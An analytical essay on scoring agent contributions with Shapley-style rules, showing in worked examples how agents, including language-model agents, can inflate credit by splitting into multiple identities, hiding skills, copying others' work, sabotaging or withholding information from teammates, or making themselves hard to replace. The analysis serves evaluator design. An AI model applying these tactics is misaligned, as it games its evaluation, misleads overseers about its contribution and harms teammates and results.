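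Agents can still gain by hiding a skill. Suppose a team produces a result of 1 if it has skill *a* and at least one of *b* and *c*. One agent has *a*, and another has both *b* and *c*. The Shapley values of the skills are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the second agent gets 1/3 if it declares both its skills. If it declares only *b*, the evaluator sees two skills that are useless without each other and gives each 1/2, so hiding the backup skill raises the agent's score from 1/3 to 1/2. This reverses the loss from copying in the complements team.

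Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, call a rule for scoring skills anonymity-proof if an agent never gains by declaring fewer of them. They proved that no such rule can also be efficient and give zero to every skill that adds nothing to the skills present. Their proof uses four skills, where *a* and *b* together produce 1, *c* and *d* together produce 1, and no other pair produces anything. If the agents declare only *a*, *b* and *d*, then *d* adds nothing and gets zero, so *a* and *b* share the whole result. If one agent has *a*, *b* and *c* and another has *d*, the first agent could hide *c* and collect 1, so it must get at least 1 for declaring all three. The same argument applies to every set of three skills. There are four such sets and each skill belongs to three of them, so the four scores would have to add up to at least 4/3, but the result of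 all four skills is worth only 1.

Ohta and colleagues therefore weakened the requirement, so that a skill must get zero only if it adds nothing to any set of skills that agents could have. Even then, an efficient, anonymity-proof rule can't always give equal scores to skills that are interchangeable in the team being scored, and it can't be additive across games.

Their own rule, the *anonymity-proof Shapley value*, fixes the relative worth of skills once and for all. Let T be the set of all skills that any agent might have, and S the set that the agents declare. The evaluator calculates each skill's Shapley value in the game with all of T, and divides the actual result in those proportions:

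score of skill s = v(S) × Shapley(s, T) / Σ Shapley(t, T)

The sum runs over the skills t in S. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, the second agent still gets 1/3 for declaring both of its skills. If it hides *c*, it gets (1/6) / (2/3 + 1/6) = 1/5. An agent can't gain by hiding skills under this rule as long as extra skills never lower the result. Declaring another skill adds the same amount to the agent's own weight and to the total weight, which can only raise its share, and the result being shared doesn't shrink.

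In exchange, scores depend on skills that nobody on the team has. If the team has only *a* and *b*, and *c* is a possible skill that nobody has, *a* gets 4/5 and *b* gets 1/5, although neither can do anything without the other. In the four-skill example, all four skills have equal weight, so when the agents declare *a*, *b* and *d*, the useless *d* gets 1/3. Ohta and colleagues measured how far the rule departs from the ordinary Shapley value in random games with 3 to 12 skills. The average distance was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

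The *anonymity-proof core*, which Yokoo and colleagues had proposed earlier, also removes the incentive to hide skills, and it guarantees that no coalition gets less than it could produce alone. In the three-skill example, it gives everything to *a* and nothing to *b* or *c*, whether the second agent declares one skill or two. In some games no division meets all these conditions, even though every set of skills has a division in its own core. For those games, Yokoo and colleagues let coalitions get less than they could produce alone, by the smallest amount that makes a solution possible. Finding a solution requires solving a linear program with on the order of n × 2ⁿ variables for n skills, whereas the anonymity-proof Shapley value requires storing only n numbers.

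Both designs require the evaluator to know every possible skill and what every combination of skills would produce. They also assume that no two identities can declare the same skill, and that agents can't claim skills they lack because the team would find out when it tried to use them. A database password held by one agent or an exclusive licence to a data set might fit these assumptions, but the ability to write Python doesn't, since every identity that runs the same language model has it. If A in the substitutes team can list its answer as two skills, its Shapley total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, just as it did when A copied itself. Yokoo and colleagues left copies of skills to future work.

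### Scoring the smallest units

For training data, the natural unit to score is the single record. Lee and colleagues propose the *Faithful Group Shapley Value* as a remedy for shell company attacks. It is the sum of the Shapley values of an owner's records. They derive it from an axiom they call faithfulness, which requires a group of records to get the same score however the other owners group theirs.

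Faithfulness and efficiency together rule out gains from splitting. If an owner divides its data between two companies, everyone else's score stays the same. The scores must still add up to the same total, so the two companies get between them what the owner got before.

Lee and colleagues prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies faithfulness and group versions of Shapley's four axioms. The argument starts with every record in its own group, where Shapley's axioms give each record its ordinary Shapley value. If some records are then combined into one group, the separate records keep their scores by faithfulness. By efficiency, the new group gets the remainder, which is the sum of its records' Shapley values. Faithfulness then guarantees the group the same score however the other records are grouped.

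The rule no longer guarantees equal treatment of owners. Two owners whose whole data sets are interchangeable can get different scores if one set contains more records, as A and B did when A's key counted as two skills. The rule also takes more computation, because each record is now a player. With Lee and colleagues' approximation, the number of model evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of records. If every record's value is instead estimated separately and added up, reaching the same accuracy takes a number of evaluations that grows roughly with the square of the number of records. Many of the coalitions are also too small to train a meaningful model. Lee and colleagues pad them with uninformative records, such as real ones with shuffled labels, a choice that could also move credit between owners.

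The guarantee holds when owners regroup a fixed set of records, but fails if an owner can add records. In the earlier example, A owns two records, B owns one, and the first, second and third distinct records add 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to performance. Each record's Shapley value is 0.292, so A gets 0.583 however it registers them. The table shows what happens if A adds a copy that doesn't affect performance when the original is present.

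| What A submits | A's total | B's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own two records | 0.583 | 0.292 |
| The same, plus a copy of one of them | 0.615 | 0.260 |
| The same, plus a copy of B's record | 0.698 | 0.177 |

Agent A gains more credit by copying B's record than by copying its own, because a copy of B's record takes credit from B's original, while a copy of A's record takes some of its credit from A.

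Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before scoring, but they describe finding a general defence against copying that also keeps the protection against splitting as an open problem. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, add precedence constraints to the Shapley value. These can require a source to arrive before anything derived from it, so that an exact copy adds nothing and scores zero. Burnat and Davidson point out that this method relies on a trustworthy record of what derives from what and doesn't check the ancestry that agents report.

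Teams of language-model agents have no obvious equivalent of a record. If the unit is a message, an agent can write two messages where one would do. In the complements team, A would raise its total from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting one indispensable message into two, without using a second identity.

### Giving small coalitions less weight

An evaluator that can't identify fixed units can keep scoring names and choose weights that make copying unprofitable. Han and colleagues worked out which weights do this. Let z(c) be an agent's average marginal contribution to coalitions of c other agents. A semivalue is a weighted sum of these averages. Suppose the agent adds k redundant copies of itself. Each identity then earns credit only in coalitions that contain none of the agent's other identities. Those are the coalitions that existed before the copying, so the averages z(c) stay the same and only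 their weights change. With ω(m, s) again as the weight on each coalition of size s in a team of m, the new weight on z(c) is:

αₖ(c) = (k + 1) × C(n − 1, c) × ω(n + k, c)

Here C(n − 1, c) is the number of coalitions of c agents that the n − 1 others can form. In a submodular game, z(c) never rises as coalitions grow, so an agent benefits when copying shifts weight towards small coalitions. Han and colleagues prove that copying never pays in any such game if and only if, for every number of copies k and every size p:

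α₀(0) + … + α₀(p) ≥ αₖ(0) + … + αₖ(p)

For example, suppose an agent in a team of three adds 3 on average when it arrives first, 2 when it arrives second and 1 when it arrives last. Adding one copy of itself changes its Shapley weights from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), which breaks the condition at the smallest size. Its raw Banzhaf weights stay at (1/4, 1/2, 1/4).

| Rule | Honest total | One copy | Two copies |
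| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley | 2 | 7/3 | 5/2 |
| Raw Banzhaf | 2 | 2 | 3/2 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust Shapley | 3/2 | 4/3 | 4/5 |

As the number of copies grows, the Shapley total approaches 3, which is what the agent would produce alone. The raw Banzhaf total equals the total the agent would get without copies times (k + 1)/2ᵏ, so it shrinks towards zero. This factor follows from the formula for αₖ(c) and requires only that the copies be redundant, not that returns diminish. If an agent alters its copies slightly to avoid detection, so that each adds at most ε when the others are present, Han and colleagues show that it gets at most (k + 1)ε more than it would from exact copies.

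Han and colleagues designed the *Robust Shapley value*, which keeps the Shapley weights for coalitions containing at least half of the other agents (rounded down). Every smaller coalition gets the Shapley weight for a coalition of that halfway size, which is lower than its usual weight. When extra members never lower the result, the scores therefore never add up to more than the team result, but they can add up to much less. If three agents could each do the whole job alone, each scores 1/6, so the scores add up to 1/2 for a result worth 1. Rescaling the scores to add up to the team result restores the incentive for an agent to copy itself. When A copies itself in the substitutes team, its total Robust Shapley score falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but the three identities' scores add up to only 1/2, so rescaling raises A's total to 2/3.

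Robust Shapley doesn't prevent pure splits either, because it leaves the weight on the largest coalition unchanged. In the complements team, A still raises its total from 1/2 to 2/3 by splitting its key in two.

These rules also do little against agents that copy somebody else's work, which Lee and colleagues call pure infringers. Suppose C copies A's key in the complements team and joins under its own name. C, which would otherwise have contributed nothing, gets a raw Banzhaf value of 1/4, while A's value falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Raw Banzhaf makes copying your own work unprofitable because each copy devalues the original, but here that loss falls on A instead of C.

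### Paying for a scarce input

Bitcoin's designers had to pay participants who could create any number of accounts for free. Its miners are computers that compete to add the next block of transactions by guessing solutions to a puzzle, and the winner takes a fixed reward. A miner's chance of winning, and so its expected reward, is proportional to the number of guesses it makes:

expected share of miner i = hᵢ / (h₁ + … + hₙ)

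Here hᵢ is miner i's computing power. A miner who splits that power among ten accounts makes the same number of guesses, so the expected reward is the same.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) proves that paying miners in proportion to their power is the only rule that pays out the whole reward, treats accounts alike, and never makes splitting or pooling profitable. If there are m accounts with one unit of power each, equal treatment gives each account 1/m of the reward. If one miner instead holds h of the m units in a single account, it must get at least h/m, because it could collect that much by splitting into h one-unit accounts. If it got more than h/m, h one-unit miners would gain by pooling. The full proof repeats this step for one large miner after another.

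Rewarding size more than proportionally discourages splitting but encourages pooling, and rewarding it less than proportionally does the reverse. Suppose two miners each have two units of computing power. If shares are proportional to the square of computing power, a miner that splits into two one-unit accounts sees its share fall from 1/2 to 1/3. But two one-unit miners facing a two-unit rival would raise their joint share from 1/3 to 1/2 by pooling. If shares are proportional to the square root, pooling no longer pays, but splitting raises a two-unit miner's share from 1/2 to 0.586.

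Knudsen and Østerdal's impossibility result doesn't apply to the proportional rule, because the rule uses a measured input instead of what coalitions would produce. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) extends the idea to several inputs. For example, an evaluator could set aside 60 percent of a reward for computing power and 40 percent for licensed data, and divide each part in proportion to what agents supplied. The percentages may depend on the total amount of each input, but not on who supplied it. Ju and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, the only other way to stop a fixed group of agents from gaining by shifting inputs among themselves is to add amounts that don't depend on their individual inputs. Equal division is one such rule, but agents can gain under it by adding names to the list.

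It also matters whether the evaluator divides the reward or gives it all to one winner. Bitcoin gives the whole reward to one randomly chosen miner, and Chen and colleagues prove that if miners dislike risk, no such rule can prevent both splitting and pooling unless it pays nothing. Two miners who merge and share their winnings have the same combined chance of winning but a steadier income, which is why most Bitcoin miners join pools. Paying each miner its fractional share of the reward removes this motive.

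An agent team would need an input that is scarce, easy to verify and equally useful whoever supplies it. Metered computation is the closest match, since the company that runs the models already bills for it, and two identities that each use half as much cost the same as one. But the evaluator would then be rewarding tokens whether or not they helped. Every guess in Bitcoin has the same chance of completing the block, whereas a thousand tokens from an agent that is making no progress are worth nothing to the team.

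Proportional pay also encourages agents to buy more of the input than the team needs. If n identical agents can buy it at a constant price, and each maximizes its own reward minus its costs, together they spend (n − 1)/n of the total reward on it. Four agents would spend three-quarters of the total reward, even if the task needed hardly any computation.

Another possible rule uses a fixed list of tests and credits each test once, to the identity that passes it. An agent can't create more tests by splitting into several identities, and passing tests is at least related to the result. This rule works when the result is a sum of separate pieces. It can't assign credit in the complements team, where the only test passes when both agents have done their part.

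An unverified input is worse than none, because agents would exaggerate it. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies this problem for creditors who divide a bankrupt estate. O'Neill had shown in 1982 that, given a few standard axioms, dividing the estate in proportion to claims is the only rule under which creditors never gain by merging or splitting claims. But creditors can also exaggerate their claims. The paper assumes that each unit of claim costs something to support, and that a false unit costs at least as much as a true one. Under the proportional rule, creditors always report truthfully only if proving a true claim is free and a false claim costs at least its face value. In some cases an extra unit of claim raises a creditor's award by almost a full unit, so a false unit has to cost that much to deter lying. In others it raises the award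 by almost nothing, so even a small cost of proof would discourage an honest claim.

Another rule works at higher costs of proof. For two creditors, it gives each the part of the estate that the other doesn't claim and divides the rest equally. If one claims the whole estate and the other claims half, they get 3/4 and 1/4. An extra unit of claim always raises an award by half a unit, so creditors report truthfully if a true unit costs at most 1/2 to prove and a false one costs at least 1/2. For N creditors, the best rule of this kind is TAL-1/N, and the limits become 1/N and 1 − 1/N. But creditors can gain by splitting or merging, depending on the estate's size relative to the claims, and the rule depends on N, which false names change.

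### Charging for identities or checking them

The remaining approach is to keep the scoring rule and make extra identities costly or detectable. Burnat and Davidson cite Douceur (2002), who argued that an open network can't stop participants from creating multiple identities without a trusted authority or a scarce resource.

Suppose each identity an agent uses reduces its payoff by a fixed fraction of the team result. If every agent on the team is indispensable and the Shapley value divides the credit, the split formula gives the number of identities an agent would use, including its original one, when nobody else splits.

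| Cost per identity (share of the result) | Team of 2 | Team of 4 | Team of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 14 | 17 |

A fee therefore has to grow with the value of the result. A fee of $10 per account may stop agents from splitting into several accounts when the result is worth $60, but it will hardly matter when the result is worth $10,000.

A fee that makes even the first extra identity unprofitable stops splitting. In a team of n, that fee is (n − 1) / [n(n + 1)] of the result, which is at most 1/6. But the evaluator can't tell an agent's first identity from its second, so it has to charge honest agents too. An honest agent then keeps only 2/(n + 1) of its score, which is two-thirds in a team of two and two-sevenths in a team of six. Refunding the money equally to every identity would cancel the fee and restore the incentive to split.

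Checking who owns each identity avoids this drawback. If the evaluator knows that two accounts belong to the same agent, it can combine them before scoring, and splitting then has no effect under any rule. Copies can sometimes be detected by their similarity, but the parts of a pure split needn't resemble each other. Burnat and Davidson list evidence that could link them, including account records, behavioural patterns, licence information and formal identity checks.

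A company that runs its own agent team may already have this evidence. If its logs record which agent spawned which, it can treat an orchestrator and all its sub-agents as one player. In an open marketplace with agents from different owners, someone would have to verify ownership from outside. Even if the evaluator knows exactly which accounts share an owner, separate agents can still gain by registering as one. To prevent that, the evaluator would have to discover that a single account has two owners.

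## Raising a score by making the rest of the team look worse

An agent with one verified identity can still inflate its score by reducing what the other agents could achieve without it. Every semivalue allows this because it is a weighted average of marginal contributions, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S is a coalition without agent i. If i can lower v(S) without lowering v(S ∪ {i}), its score rises by the drop times the weight on S.

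In the substitutes team, A and B can each do the whole job alone. Suppose A rewrites their shared tools so that B can produce nothing alone, and the disruption reduces the team's result by a fifth. Then v(A) = v(AB) = 0.8 and v(B) = 0. A's leave-one-out score rises from 0 to 0.8, and its Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a manipulation gain of 1.6. Under equal division, A's score depends only on v(AB), so it falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

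With two agents, the Shapley formula reduces to:

Shapley_A = [v(AB) + v(A) − v(B)] / 2

So A gains if its sabotage lowers v(B) by more than it lowers v(AB) and v(A) combined. In the example, v(B) falls by 1 and the other two fall by a total of 0.4. A would still gain if the sabotage destroyed 49 percent of the team's result. Under leave-one-out, A gains whenever v(B) falls by more than v(AB) does.

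In the complements team, B already produces nothing alone, so A cannot reduce B's solo output, and damaging the team's result can only lower A's score. Sabotage raises an agent's score when it harms teammates who could otherwise replace that agent.

If there are several such agents, the number the saboteur has to disable to raise its score depends on the scoring rule. Suppose A, B and C can each do the whole job, and A disables only B without lowering the team's result. A's Shapley value rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and so does C's, although C took no part in the sabotage. A's leave-one-out score stays at 0 because C can still replace A. To raise that score, A has to disable both B and C.

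### The claim that sabotage doesn't pay

Yang and colleagues argue that the Shapley value discourages sabotage because harming other agents lowers the values of coalitions, which leaves less credit to divide. The example contradicts this. The total credit falls from 1 to 0.8, but A goes from receiving half of it to receiving all of it, so A's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

They also discuss credit hoarding, in which one agent suppresses the others to inflate its own credit. Their remedy has two parts. One is the Shapley value itself, which they argue leaves little to gain from suppression because it is efficient and symmetric. But in the example, the scores are efficient even after the sabotage, and symmetry doesn't apply once B can no longer do what A can.

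The other part divides each agent's Shapley value among its messages, using labels from a judge model. The weights on an agent's messages always sum to 1, so the division can't reduce the agent's total. It could still make individual messages less rewarding in training, but the judge's instructions call for a positive label if a message advances the agent's own contribution, whether or not it helps the team. A message that makes B dependent on A meets that criterion.

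A separate procedure looks for the first harmful message in a run, but only when the run fails completely. Sabotage that lowers the result from 1 to 0.8 wouldn't trigger it.

The replay method in the same framework does protect against this, though, because it rewinds to before A's first turn. If that also restores the shared tools, B produces 1 again. The table compares A's scores when the evaluator leaves the damage in place and when it undoes the damage before measuring v(B).

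| Rule | Honest | Sabotage, damage left in place | Sabotage, damage undone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Shapley and both Banzhaf values | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Equal division | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the damage is undone, A loses under every rule. So under both Shapley and leave-one-out, the claim holds in this example only if the evaluator measures B's solo result from a clean start.

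### Comparisons the agent can't influence

Designers of incentive schemes have long relied on the same principle, which is to subtract an amount that the agent's own behaviour can't change. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, applied it to learning agents. They start from a measure G of how well the whole system does. An agent's reward is G minus the value G would have if some part of the system were fixed at a preset null state:

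rewardᵢ = G(actual states) − G(states with i's part fixed)

Researchers now usually call this a *difference reward*. Its earlier name, the wonderful life utility, comes from the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be had he never lived. If the term subtracted from the team score G doesn't depend on what the agent does, a change in that agent's behaviour alone changes its reward and G by the same amount. An agent that lowers G by 0.2 also lowers its own reward by 0.2.

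This guarantee depends on how much of the system the evaluator fixes. Wolpert and colleagues prove it for an agent's *effect set*, which is all the states, of any agent at any time, that the agent's starting state can influence. If A can disable B, B's later states belong to A's effect set. If the evaluator fixes only A's own actions, B stays disabled in the comparison, so sabotage raises A's reward from 0 to 0.8, as under leave-one-out. If the evaluator also fixes B's states, the subtracted term is 0 whether or not A sabotages B, so A's reward is 1 if it is honest and 0.8 if it isn't.

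However, the reward is now a poor measure of A's contribution. If A does nothing and B does the whole job, A still gets 1. In a team where every agent reads all earlier messages, the first agent's effect set covers nearly everything that follows, so its reward is close to the team result minus a constant.

Wolpert and colleagues measured how much rewarding agents with the team result slows their learning. In their simulation, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar, and each night's value peaked at six visitors. When all nights counted equally, agents rewarded with the overall total took 6,500 weeks to settle on the best outcome, more than 30 times as long as agents with difference rewards, because one agent's choice is hard to detect in a total that depends on 168 agents. Under a third scheme, which divided each night's value equally among its visitors, the overall total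 got worse over time.

In the bar problem, agents hardly affect one another, so Wolpert and colleagues could fix each agent's own choice and ignore the rest of its effect set. Their simulation therefore shows how much faster agents learn from difference rewards, but it doesn't test whether an agent can raise its reward by sabotaging its teammates.

Economists had used the principle earlier to get people to report honestly how much they value a shared decision. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) proposes paying each person the total value that everyone else reports for the chosen option, minus an amount that doesn't depend on that person's own report. Each person's payoff is then the group's total value minus a constant, so nobody gains by misreporting. Clarke's version, from *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971), subtracts the most value that the others could have obtained without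 that person.

Clarke's rule prevents an agent from gaining by misreporting its own values, but not from gaining by influencing what the others report. Suppose a team is choosing between databases X and Y. Agent A values X at 3 and Y at 0, while the others together value Y at 2 and X at 0. The team chooses X, and the rule deducts the 2 that the others lost from A's 3, which leaves A with 1. If A first convinces the others that Y is slow, so that they report a value of only 0.5 for it, the rule deducts 0.5 and A keeps 2.5.

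Difference rewards and Clarke payments also give up efficiency, as leave-one-out scores do.

### How damage gets into the comparison

Agents that work in sequence have many ways to influence the comparison, because each one acts on what earlier agents left behind. Suppose A deletes a configuration file at turn 2 and restores it at turn 8. An evaluator who replays the run from turn 5 without A finds that the team fails, and credits A with the whole result. If the replay started before turn 2, the team would succeed without A. The final output of the original run is the same as if A had never deleted the file, so an evaluator who looks only at the output would not detect the deletion.

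Rewinding the conversation may not undo changes an agent has made to a shared repository or database. Even an exact replay, as Chen and colleagues define it, reproduces damage that A did before the run began. For example, if A wrote the team's only documentation last week and left out the steps that B would need, B starts today's replay without them.

Withholding information has a similar effect without breaking anything. Suppose A finds the address of a data source and gives B the figures but not the address. If the evaluator removes A halfway through the run, B can't get any more figures, though B may find the address itself if the evaluator restarts the run without A. But teams often keep notes from one task to the next, and an honest A would have written the address down. Leaving it out of the notes keeps A's leave-one-out score high on every later task, even if the evaluator replays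 each of those tasks in full.

Other agents can also come to depend on the messages A sends. When an evaluator replaces an agent's message with an empty one, the agents that read it receive an input they would otherwise rarely or never see. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting bias in the estimated credit doesn't shrink as the evaluator runs more replays. The bias disappears if no later agent reads the message. An agent could therefore try to raise its score by getting its messages into as many other agents' inputs as possible, or by writing a plan in shorthand that only its own later messages explain.

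Their own method, C3, gives less scope for this because it compares each message with alternatives from the same agent. Suppose A can lock the team's data at the start, and later unlocks it only half the time. The team always succeeds if A leaves the data open but only half the time if A locks it, so locking scores 0.5 lower. A's later message scores well if it unlocks the data and equally badly if it doesn't, so A gains nothing on average.

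This protection has two gaps. If A always unlocks the data in time, locking it doesn't change the final reward, so C3 neither rewards nor penalizes the locking. If A locks the data in every sampled alternative, C3 has no unlocked version to compare with, so the penalty disappears.

To rule out sabotage, an evaluator has to restore everything the agent could have touched, including files, notes and other agents' memories, to its state before the agent joined. If the agent has worked with the team for months, that state may no longer exist. Other agents may also have been trained alongside the agent and never learned to work without it.

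### Making oneself hard to replace

Managers face the same incentive. Shleifer and Vishny argued in *Management Entrenchment* (1989) that managers choose investments that are worth more under their own leadership than under anyone else's. These investments make the managers costly to replace, so they can demand higher pay and more freedom.

Suppose a manager can choose between two projects. The first is worth 10 whoever runs it. The second is worth 9 under this manager and 5 under the best available replacement. Shareholders prefer the first, but the manager's leave-one-out score, measured against that replacement, is 0 for the first project and 4 for the second. If the manager can bargain for pay equal to that score, shareholders keep 5 from the second project instead of 10 from the first. The manager hasn't sabotaged anyone in the ordinary sense, and may run the second project very well.

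In *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (1996), Stole and Zwiebel model a firm that bargains separately with workers it can't immediately replace. Either side can reopen the wage agreement at any time. The resulting wages and profits match the Shapley values of a game in which the firm is indispensable. The firm hires more workers than it otherwise would, because each additional worker weakens the bargaining position of the rest.

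The three-agent team from the first section shows why. A firm with one indispensable worker is a complements team, so the firm and the worker each get 1/2. If the firm hires a second worker who can do the same job, output stays at 1, but the firm's Shapley value rises to 2/3 and each worker gets 1/6. The firm would therefore pay up to 1/6 of its output to hire the second worker, even though that worker doesn't increase output.

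The workers have the opposite incentive. If one of them makes the other unable to do the job, its Shapley value rises from 1/6 back to 1/2. It would gain even if output fell to 0.4, because half of that is 0.2, which is more than 1/6. An evaluator who keeps a spare agent in case another fails therefore gives each of the two agents a strong reason to disable the other, unless the scores come from a clean comparison.

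### What Shapley's immunity theorem covers

Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, prove that the Shapley value is the only rule that resists certain manipulations by groups of agents and meets three of the Shapley value's four standard properties, all except additivity. This holds for teams of any size except two, where other rules also qualify.

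It covers two kinds of manipulation by a group M. In one, M lowers its own result, for example by underreporting it, while every other coalition's result stays the same. In the other, called internal reallocation, M changes how much its members appear to achieve separately, without changing the result of M as a whole or the amount that outsiders add to M or to any part of it. Under the Shapley value, neither manipulation raises M's total score.

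Their example is a company that advertises through search, display and email. Email alone scores −10, because customers treat it as spam. Email and search together score 40, email and display score 1, and all three score 54. Suppose the managers of email and search reassign 12 points of their joint success to email alone, raising its solo score to 2. Display adds as much to email as before, so email and display together now score 13. Under the Shapley formula, email gains 6 points and search loses 6, so their combined total doesn't change.

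Now suppose they raise email's solo score to 2 but leave the score for email and display at 1. Display then appears to add 12 fewer points when it joins email. The Shapley value gives that comparison a weight of 1/6, so display loses 2 points, and email and search gain 2 between them. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the group has changed what an outsider appears to contribute.

It doesn't cover sabotage of outsiders either. An internal reallocation must leave the result of every coalition of outsiders unchanged, but when A disables B, v(B) falls from 1 to 0. The sabotage isn't underreporting, because underreporting lowers only the manipulating group's own result. A theorem about three or more agents also wouldn't apply to the two-agent example, but adding a third agent who contributes nothing would leave A's and B's Shapley values unchanged, and the sabotage would still violate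 the condition on outsiders.

Strong monotonicity, a property that makes the Shapley value attractive, also guarantees that some sabotage goes unpunished. Under this property, an agent's score never falls if none of its marginal contributions falls, so agents can't lose by contributing more. But if A lowers v(B) without reducing what any coalition containing A achieves, all of A's marginal contributions stay the same or rise, so A's score can't fall. Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only efficient rule that satisfies strong monotonicity and treats interchangeable agents equally.

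Basteck and Huettner also consider a stronger condition, which allows a group to change outsiders' apparent contributions, as in the second advertising example. The group still can't change what outsiders achieve by themselves or the result of any coalition that contains the whole group. With three or more agents, equal division is the only efficient rule that treats interchangeable agents equally and never rewards such a change.

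The proof takes everyone except agent i as the manipulating group. If that group can't gain, i's score can depend only on i's solo result, the result of everyone else together, and the full team's result, v(N). For any such values, there is a team of interchangeable agents with the same three results. Each agent in that team must get an equal share, v(N)/n, so i must get the same score in the original team.

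Even this stronger condition doesn't cover disabling an outsider. Equal division deters the sabotage in the example simply because A's score depends only on the team result and the number of names. If sabotage leaves the team result unchanged, A is indifferent to it. A can also still gain by adding names to the list.

An evaluator might try combining the two rules. A result by Casajus and Huettner from 2014, which Basteck and Huettner restate, identifies the efficient rules that treat interchangeable agents equally and never lower an agent's score when neither the team result nor any of its marginal contributions falls. With three or more agents, they are exactly the weighted averages of Shapley and equal division. If the Shapley value has weight α, A's score in the example after sabotage is:

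0.8α + 0.4(1 − α) = 0.4 + 0.4α

A scores 0.5 by being honest, whatever the value of α, so the average deters this sabotage only if the Shapley weight is at most 1/4. If the sabotage lowers the team result to r instead of 0.8, A gains whenever r exceeds 1/(1 + α). As the team's loss approaches zero, only pure equal division removes the gain.

### Changing how reliable other agents are

Sabotage can make an agent fail more often without disabling it completely. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (Bachrach, Meir and colleagues, 2011) introduced a model of such failures, in which each agent works with a given probability, independently of the others. A coalition's value is the probability that its working members can complete the task.

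In one example, a message can travel over a direct link or over a route of three links, and each link works half the time. The message gets through with probability 9/16. If the owner of the direct link cuts one of the three links in the other route, that probability falls to 1/2. But the direct link's leave-one-out score rises from 7/16 to 1/2, and its Shapley value rises from 0.484 to 0.5.

*Cooperative Max Games and Agent Failures* (Bachrach, Savani and Shah, 2014) asks whether agents would want to sabotage one another. In a max game, several agents attempt the same task and the team uses the best solution. If two agents each succeed half the time, the team succeeds with probability 0.75 and each agent has a Shapley value of 0.375. If one agent reduces the other's success rate to 0.1, the team's success rate falls to 0.55, but the saboteur's Shapley value rises to 0.475.

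This incentive provably exists in all max games. An agent adds value to a coalition only if it succeeds and every better member fails. It then adds the difference in value between its own solution and the best one the weaker members would have supplied. Making better members fail more often gives the agent more chances to contribute, and making weaker members fail more often increases that difference. So making others less reliable never lowers an agent's Shapley value. Becoming more reliable itself raises that value, so the agent has an incentive to do good work as well as to sabotage others.

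The "no sabotage" theorem covers a narrower case, in which all agents have the same failure rate and an agent can change only that shared rate. For example, an agent might choose when the team works, and a bad time slot would affect everyone equally. Under the Shapley value, no agent gains by choosing a worse slot, because the harm to its own reliability outweighs the benefit of weaker competition.

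Whether scores rise when agents get worse depends on the scoring rule. With two equally able agents who each succeed with probability p, an agent's leave-one-out score is p(1 − p), the probability that it succeeds and the other fails. If the common success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the team's success rate falls from 0.99 to 0.75, but both leave-one-out scores rise from 0.09 to 0.25. Both Shapley values fall, from 0.495 to 0.375. With three agents, the raw Banzhaf value can also rise as agents get worse. Each agent's value increases from 0.25 when none of them ever fails to 0.296 when each fails a third of the time.

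Bachrach and colleagues suggest making "no sabotage" a separate requirement for scoring rules, and ask how it would interact with Shapley's axioms. Equal division would meet this requirement whenever making agents less reliable never improves the team result.

Istrate, Bonchiş and Brînduşescu (2019), in *Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability*, studied an attacker that wants to lower a rival's Shapley value, whatever happens to its own score. The attacker has a limited budget for changing other agents' reliability. In a removal attack, the only change it can make is to cause chosen agents to fail completely.

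Two of their games involve authors and papers. In the full credit game, a coalition gets credit for a paper if it contains at least one of the paper's authors. In the full obligation game, it gets credit only if it contains all of them. For a paper with two authors, the first game is the same as the earlier substitutes team, and the second is the same as the complements team. If everyone is reliable, the Shapley value divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors in both games.

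Removing a coauthor has opposite effects on a rival's score in the two games. Suppose a rival has written one paper with Y and another with Z, each worth 2, so its Shapley value is 2. If the attacker removes Y, the rival's score rises to 3 in the full credit game, because it no longer shares the credit for that paper. In the full obligation game, the rival loses the paper and its score falls to 1. Istrate and colleagues prove that no removal attack can lower a rival's score in the full credit game. The same holds in three games that measure how central a person is in a network.

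An attacker who can both raise and lower reliability has more options. In the full credit game, it can lower the rival's score by making the rival's co-authors more reliable, so they take more of the credit, while in the full obligation game it makes them less reliable. If every paper has two authors, the attacker can find the best attack in either game simply by starting with the co-author whose joint work with the rival is worth most relative to the cost of changing that co-author's reliability.

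With more authors per paper, finding the best removal attack in the full obligation game is NP-hard, even though the Shapley values are easy to calculate. The attacker has to choose co-authors who together appear on as much of the rival's work as the budget allows, and once one author of a paper is removed, removing another does no further damage to that paper. As with the search for a profitable split, this difficulty is little protection in a team of six, because an attacker could check every set of agents.

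In both authorship games, an agent's score depends only on itself and its co-authors. An attacker therefore keeps the same score if it shares no papers with the rival or with the people it removes. It gains nothing if the evaluator pays agents their Shapley values, but it may overtake the rival if the evaluator keeps only the highest-ranked agents.

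## Moving effort to the steps that are scored

An agent can also inflate its score by putting its effort into what the evaluator measures and neglecting the rest. Economists call this the multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort among several activities, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test results. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the teacher has a reason to spend less time on those.

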